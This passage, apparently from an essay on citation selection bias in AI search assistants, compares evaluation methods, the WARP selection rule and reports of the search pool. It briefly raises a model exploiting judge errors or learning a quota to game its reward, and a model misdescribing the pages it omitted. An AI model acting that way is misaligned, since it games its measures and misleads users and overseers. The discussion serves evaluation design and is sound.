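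Good evidence supports the objection to labels. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) found only weak correlations between automatic scores and human judgements of how well summaries covered political views. In Dai and colleagues' tests, models that saw only an article's text identified its political leaning 54% to 64% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Scoring methods have since improved. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that scores from language models were strong measures of coverage and faithfulness, while older measures based on matching words were not. Even with better average accuracy, a model could still exploit the remaining errors.

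Pools of known composition avoid most of this problem. Researchers could take studies from systematic reviews that already record what each study found, or have people label the pages before training begins. A citation points to a particular page, so the scoring program can look up that page's label without a judge. FairPO used 1,000 training sets of documents for each of its tasks. The same number of 20-page pools would need 20,000 labels, which is expensive but feasible for a large developer. Scoring the answer's text would still require a judge, and a model might behave differently with these pools than with live search results.

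Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure fails once it becomes a target. The summaries produced by training only on polarity are a mild example, since they scored better than human summaries while their content got worse. A low selection shift would likewise be weak evidence that a model selects representatively if the model was trained to minimise that shift on the same pools with the same labels.

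Some measurements could still work. A developer could train on the links in one set of pools, then test the model on new subjects, with different human labellers, and on things the reward left out, such as each side's share of the text. Mirrored pools and label swaps would also help, because a model that has learned only a quota or a way to exploit the judge should do badly on at least some of these tests.

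Held-out tests lose value if developers keep consulting them. Duan and colleagues describe one of their own evaluations as exploratory because they had already looked at results on the held-out questions. An outside auditor should therefore keep some pools private and replace them regularly. The argument for auditing without training best supports keeping the audit separate from the training, and it doesn't give developers a good reason to leave a known bias in place.

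### Choosing citations by a stated rule

Some designs avoid the risks of training by taking the choice away from the model. A program could select pages by a published rule and give the model only those to write from. A model that receives five pages and has to use them all has little room to select.

*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for questions about what people think of a product or service. A language model labels every review in advance on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. For each question, the program repeatedly adds the review that brings the selection closest to a target mix of labels, usually the mix among all reviews on the subject.

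The program measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that shares of the selection would have to move along the scale to match the target. Unlike the divergence measures described earlier, it treats confusing neighbouring positions as a smaller mistake than confusing opposite ones. Suppose 60% of pages find that the employment policy reduces employment, 30% find no effect and 10% find that it raises employment. Selecting three pages from the first group and two from the last gives a distance of 0.3 steps, because 30% of the selection would have to move one step. Selecting three from the first group and two from the middle gives a distance of 0.1.

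On hotel reviews, the rule cut the distance from 13.6 under ordinary relevance ranking to 2.8, on a scale where neighbouring positions are 10 apart. The same labels defined both the target and the score, which could have made the rule look better than it was. Thakur and colleagues therefore compared the target with one based on the reviewers' own star ratings and found an average distance of 2.9. Even if that whole difference were added to the rule's distance and subtracted from the ranking's, the rule's would be at most 5.6 and the ranking's at least 10.7. However, star ratings are easier to check than the conclusions of research papers.

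The better selection also improved the answers. A panel of five language models compared answers based on five reviews chosen by the rule with answers based on the five most relevant reviews. It preferred the rule's answers on 51 questions and the others on 8, with 97 ties. In both cases the model was instructed to represent opinions proportionally, so the instruction didn't make up for a skewed set of reviews. A method that chose varied opinions did about as well as the rule, with 54 wins and 7 losses. The rule beat that method, by 8 points, only when the panel judged whether answers reflected how common each view was. The two were about equal when it judged whether answers mentioned every view.

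Outsiders can rerun a stated rule and check every choice, which they can't do with a trained model. Knowing the rule also helps readers interpret the links. If they know that the program chose pages in proportion to the pool, they can infer roughly what the search found from three yes links and two no links.

The main obstacle for a web assistant is that nobody has labelled the pages in advance. The assistant would have to label 20 pages before it could answer, and the labels would be least reliable on the contested questions where they matter most. The rule would also need quality weights, or it would include weak pages just to fill a side's share. Nor can the rule correct a skewed pool. Thakur and colleagues warn that people with strong opinions write more reviews, so a summary that matches the reviews exactly may give a false impression of what customers in general think.

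A cheaper option is to have the model write several answers and show the user the one with the smallest shift among those of acceptable quality. If the model chose pages at random in the employment example, each answer would have a 40% chance of matching the 60:40 split, and at least one of five answers would match it 92% of the time. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* found that choosing among several summaries worked better than changing the prompt. This method doesn't help if the model cites five yes pages every time, and errors in the labels can affect which answer is chosen.

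### Telling the reader what the search found

An assistant could also keep its choice of citations and add a summary of the pool. For the employment question, a line under the answer might read: "The search found 20 pages, of which 12 conclude that the policy reduces employment and 8 conclude that it does not. The six well-designed studies are evenly split." A reader who never opens a link would still learn that the search found opposing pages as well as the five yes links.

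Software should write this line from the search log, because the model that left out the pages supporting a "no" answer might also leave them out of its description. The software should merge copies of the same article before counting. It should also show the queries, since "20 of 20 pages agree" means little if the search was for one side's evidence. Even an accurate count could encourage readers to treat pages as votes, so the line should mention study quality whenever the assistant has a reliable rating.

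Reporting the pool doesn't require labels as accurate as a selection rule does. A wrong label changes a count by one in the report, but under a rule it can change which pages the reader sees. Readers who disagree about the right standard can also use the same report, because they can compare the links with whichever part of the pool they think matters. But the report only helps if people read it, and none of the studies above tested whether such a line changes what readers believe. An experiment could show some participants the five yes links alone and others the same links with the line, then compare how confident each group is that the policy reduces employment.
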